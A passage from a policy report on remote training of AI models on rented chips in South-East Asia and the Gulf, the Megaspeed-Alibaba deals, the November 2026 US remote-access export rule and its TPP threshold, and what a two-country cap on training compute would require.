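The chips then train the model in steps. In each step, groups of chips process different batches of data, calculate how the model's parameters should change, then combine their results and update the parameters. The heavy data traffic between chips stays inside the data centre, while the engineers in California receive measurements of the model's progress and send corrections. When the run ends, Alder can download the weights, or leave them in Abu Dhabi and sell access to the model from there.

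When a company trains a model remotely, code, data and weights may all cross a border, but the chips stay where they are. People can also carry the data on hard drives instead of sending it over a network. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers containing Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and the engineers planned to take the finished model home.

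### Why controls on shipping chips missed it

Export controls on chips apply when someone sends a chip abroad or passes it to a new user there. A company that rents computing time never receives the chip. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

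This gap became more important in November 2023, when the United States extended its licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies abroad. These companies then needed a licence to buy H100s for a data centre in Malaysia, but they could still rent the same chips from a Singaporean company.

### Chinese companies in South-East Asia

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. The practice had grown since April, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

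In one case that The Wall Street Journal described the same month, the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat bought 32 racks holding about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for about $100 million. Indosat's customer for the computing power was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. Indosat bought the racks from Aivres, a Californian server manufacturer with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government had blacklisted in 2023.

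The largest known arrangements involve Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia hardware for data centres in the region. *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, describes internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware came to US$13.3 billion (the headline uses Singapore dollars). Some of the largest transactions were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for computing capacity in South-East Asia.

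One entry records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, and another records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems. Both come to about $3.5 million per system, a little more than Indosat paid for each rack of 72 chips. If Apex's 440 systems were such racks, they would have contained about 32,000 chips.

The table shows estimates of how much training each arrangement could support. They are based on counting a Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s and assuming that each of the 300 Malaysian servers held eight H100s.

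| Arrangement | H100-equivalents | Most it could train in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in Malaysia, rented by the engineers' employer | 2,400 | 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| INF Tech's racks in Indonesia | 5,800 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Apex's order for 440 systems | 79,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Apex's order would therefore have been large enough for a training run above a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, and could have supported a run half the size of Grok 4's. But the records do not show who used the computing power, or that Chinese companies used it remotely. They are good evidence that a Chinese company could arrange to rent capacity on this scale, but not that anyone trained a frontier model with it.

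### What investigators suspect about Megaspeed

American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 because they suspected it of routing chips to buyers in China, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). That would be smuggling, whereas renting out chips in Malaysia could be legal. In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list that month.

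On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies to its Entity List. Companies on the list need a licence to receive goods under American export law, and the department will normally refuse such licences. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion without saying that any had occurred. The Reuters records do not show hardware reaching China either. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions. Ng's *What is Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is also under investigation over suspected false declarations linked to server purchases.

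Even if every chip stayed in South-East Asia, it may be hard to decide whether Apex was renting the chips or, in effect, buying them. Cheong and Liang (2026) found in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for a contract. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, alleged that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. A customer that pays for chips in advance and can claim them if the supplier fails has some of the rights of an owner. A cap that treated owned and rented chips differently would encourage such contracts.

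### What the November rule requires

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access by controlling the supply of chips. A company now needs a licence to send or transfer advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is, so Apex's registration in Singapore would not exempt it.

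The rule also applies if a data centre buys chips to serve a local bank and later wants to rent them to Alibaba. Its owner or operator needs a licence first. Morrison Foerster noted that this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale, and that chips built into a foreign-made server are still covered.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise, the Bureau of Industry and Security says, they may "face future export restrictions". The bureau will consider each application individually, without presuming refusal. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which videos or products to show users, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security.

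The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. The exemption for American companies depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only these destination licences, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a licence to supply Alibaba above the threshold.

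The bureau also warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, require new licences for their chips, lower their status under American export law or blacklist companies there. Malaysia could face these penalties for failing to police its data centres, even though it had no part in writing the rule.

### How much training the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. Five of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks would exceed that total. In 90 days, 760 H100s could do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than twice MIRI's proposed ceiling, but the same chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

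TPP measures how fast a customer can compute, whereas a training cap limits the total computation. A customer with access to 760 H100s for a year could do about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP without reaching the point where the rule requires a licence. To prevent a run of C FLOP from finishing within t seconds, the TPP threshold would have to be no higher than:

15,800 × C ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × t)

The table applies this formula to three possible ceilings.

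| Ceiling on one run | Threshold to prevent it within 90 days | Threshold to prevent it within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.1 million TPP | 1.3 million TPP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 51 million TPP | 12.5 million TPP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 510 million TPP | 125 million TPP |

The American threshold is therefore about right for a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP if nobody trains for longer than a year. It is about ten times stricter than a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP requires, and almost ten times too loose for MIRI's ceiling. These figures apply if a developer keeps all its rented chips in one place.

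### Training split between sites

The rule counts a data centre's computing power together with that of any "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as one. Two buildings in Johor that the same company ran as a single system would count together. It is less clear whether sites would count together if a developer rented them from several unrelated companies and connected them with its own software, since each company might know only about its own few hundred chips.

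The wording also leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all customers combined. In its explanation, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to computing for "an entity" from a listed country and in another to computing for "companies". If the threshold applies to each customer, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies without a licence, and one developer might secretly control several of those companies. If it applies to the combined total, the data centre would need a licence once it rented to a second company.

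A developer would need at least 43 sites below the threshold to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Connecting them would be difficult because chips normally combine their results after every step. With a trillion-parameter model, each exchange between two sites might take 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second, while the step might take 20 seconds.

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. At 20 seconds a step, the sites would train for two hours and 47 minutes between exchanges, and the 27-minute exchanges would make the run about 16% longer.

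Douillard's team tested the method on small models. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a ten-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with chips on three continents. The training run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 6% of MIRI's ceiling. Google has trained much larger models across several data centres, but it owns the sites and the fast network between them.

Splitting a frontier run among 43 rented sites would therefore be very risky, since nobody is known to have trained a leading model that way. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would be far easier to evade. Two sites with 160 H100s each could together exceed it in about 90 days, and neither site would come near the American threshold.

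A developer could also split a run over time, which requires no fast connection between sites. Alder could rent 32,000 H100s from one company for 30 days, save the weights, and continue with a second company and then a third. Each company would host about a third of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A threshold on computing power would still cover each rental, but a limit on total computation would work only if somebody combined the three companies' records.

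### Whether a cloud company can recognise training

Whether the November rule applies depends mainly on who the customer is. A cap would also depend on what the customer uses the chips for, since running existing models would remain legal.

Customers' bills offer a simple first check for large training runs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million hours of H100 time, so a customer that has paid for only a few million hours cannot have completed one. At $2.50 an hour, a fairly typical price in 2025, the run would cost about $170 million. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1.7 million, and bills of that size are too common to be suspicious.

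For larger customers, the cloud company would have to tell training from inference by how the chips are used. A main training run keeps thousands of chips close to full power day and night for weeks, with regular bursts of traffic as they combine results. Inference rises and falls with users' demand, and each request needs relatively few chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies could use this kind of technical data to classify their customers' work without reading the code or data.

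That should work well if a developer doesn't try to hide its training, but a developer could hide it by mixing it with permitted work. Suppose it rents 50,000 H100s to serve a popular chatbot and uses a third of them for training. Those chips would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months, while use of the rest would follow the normal daily pattern of demand.

Newer training methods can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it according to the results. The chips spend much of their time generating the attempts, which is inference, the same process that runs when people use a finished model. Some chips can also encrypt a customer's work so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

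A cloud company could require customers with very large rentals to keep records of their work, and let inspectors rerun samples of it, as MIRI proposes. This depends on the company being willing to monitor its customers. Google DeepMind trains on Google's own chips, so no independent cloud company monitors it. An Emirati cloud company might also be reluctant to report an Emirati developer. Checks by cloud companies are therefore better suited to offshore training on rented chips than to displacement by a developer that owns its data centre.

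### How cloud companies check their customers

A cloud company also has to know who its customers really are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal.

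The November rule makes similar checks part of export control. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must examine who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by refusing to ask questions.

Ownership checks would easily have identified Apex, whose registered address is in a building that Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada lease. An independent reseller would be harder, because it might rent 5,000 chips in Malaysia and divide them among 20 customers whose names the data centre's owner never sees. Each company in the chain would have to pass on its customers' names, and somebody would have to verify them.

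Renting out chips still gives a government more control than selling them. The provider can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas a government that discovers a forbidden training run on exported chips has to persuade or coerce their owner. A provider that wants more American chips also has a reason to cooperate.

### Objections to the rule

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes that China had used for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The objections so far come mainly from businesses and their lawyers, who have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

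The law firm Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider contesting the 12 million TPP threshold and the way the rule combines linked sites. Cloud companies with many sites may have to keep the machines that serve Chinese customers apart from the rest. The firm also called some of the bureau's statements about older rentals "significant but contestable". Data centres that signed contracts when the bureau's published advice allowed remote access may object to being treated as past offenders.

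The rule also covers more than training. If a Chinese bank or carmaker rented a large amount of computing to run finished models, that computing would count towards the threshold, because only recommender systems are exempt. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, reported that Alibaba had warned the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. The breadth makes sense if the aim is to deny China computing power, but a cap meant to stop only the largest training runs would not need to cover the running of finished models.

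Others doubt whether the bureau can enforce the rule. The bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The bureau's own staff will have to interpret the text, decide on licences and investigate data centres in South-East Asia, where it has few people. Like other export controls, the rule does little to restrict a data centre that already has all the chips it needs.

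### What a two-country cap would need

The November rule's restrictions on remote access do not apply to American customers, so Alder could rent the data centre near Abu Dhabi now and train as large a model as it liked. The rule has a different purpose, but it would be a useful starting point for limiting offshore training.

| | November rule | Two-country cap on offshore training |
|---|---|---|
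| Customers restricted | Companies from Macau and arms-embargoed countries | American companies as well |
| What counts | Computing power available at one time | Total computation used for a model |
| Licence decisions | Case by case | Refusal for any run above the ceiling |
| Chips covered | Chips under American export law | Chinese chips as well |
| Who receives the records | The US government | Both governments, or inspectors they trust |

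The rule could also prevent displacement only if it covered every customer in the world, including data-centre owners that train their own models. It would then intrude on other countries as much as any cap on goods. A rule limited to American and Chinese customers would be much easier to defend abroad, but it would not prevent displacement.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department directly control foreigners' access to American technology over a network, even when no chips are sold or transferred. The November rule instead relies on the older controls on goods. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would be most useful for chips already installed abroad, but it covers only foreign users, so Congress would need another law to restrict Alder.

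A cap on persons would forbid Alder and Alibaba to rent chips abroad for runs above the ceiling, without relying on the chip supply. China's cooperation would make enforcement much easier. At present, Washington has to use Singaporean company records to find out what an Alibaba subsidiary is doing, and Beijing has no reason to help. Under a cap, Beijing could demand Alibaba's contracts and question its engineers, as long as it wanted the limit to hold.

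Washington would be in the same position with American companies. The monthly reports under the November rule would reveal a forbidden run only if they included customers and computing time. They would not cover Alder's run near Abu Dhabi, because the Emirates is not one of the five countries.
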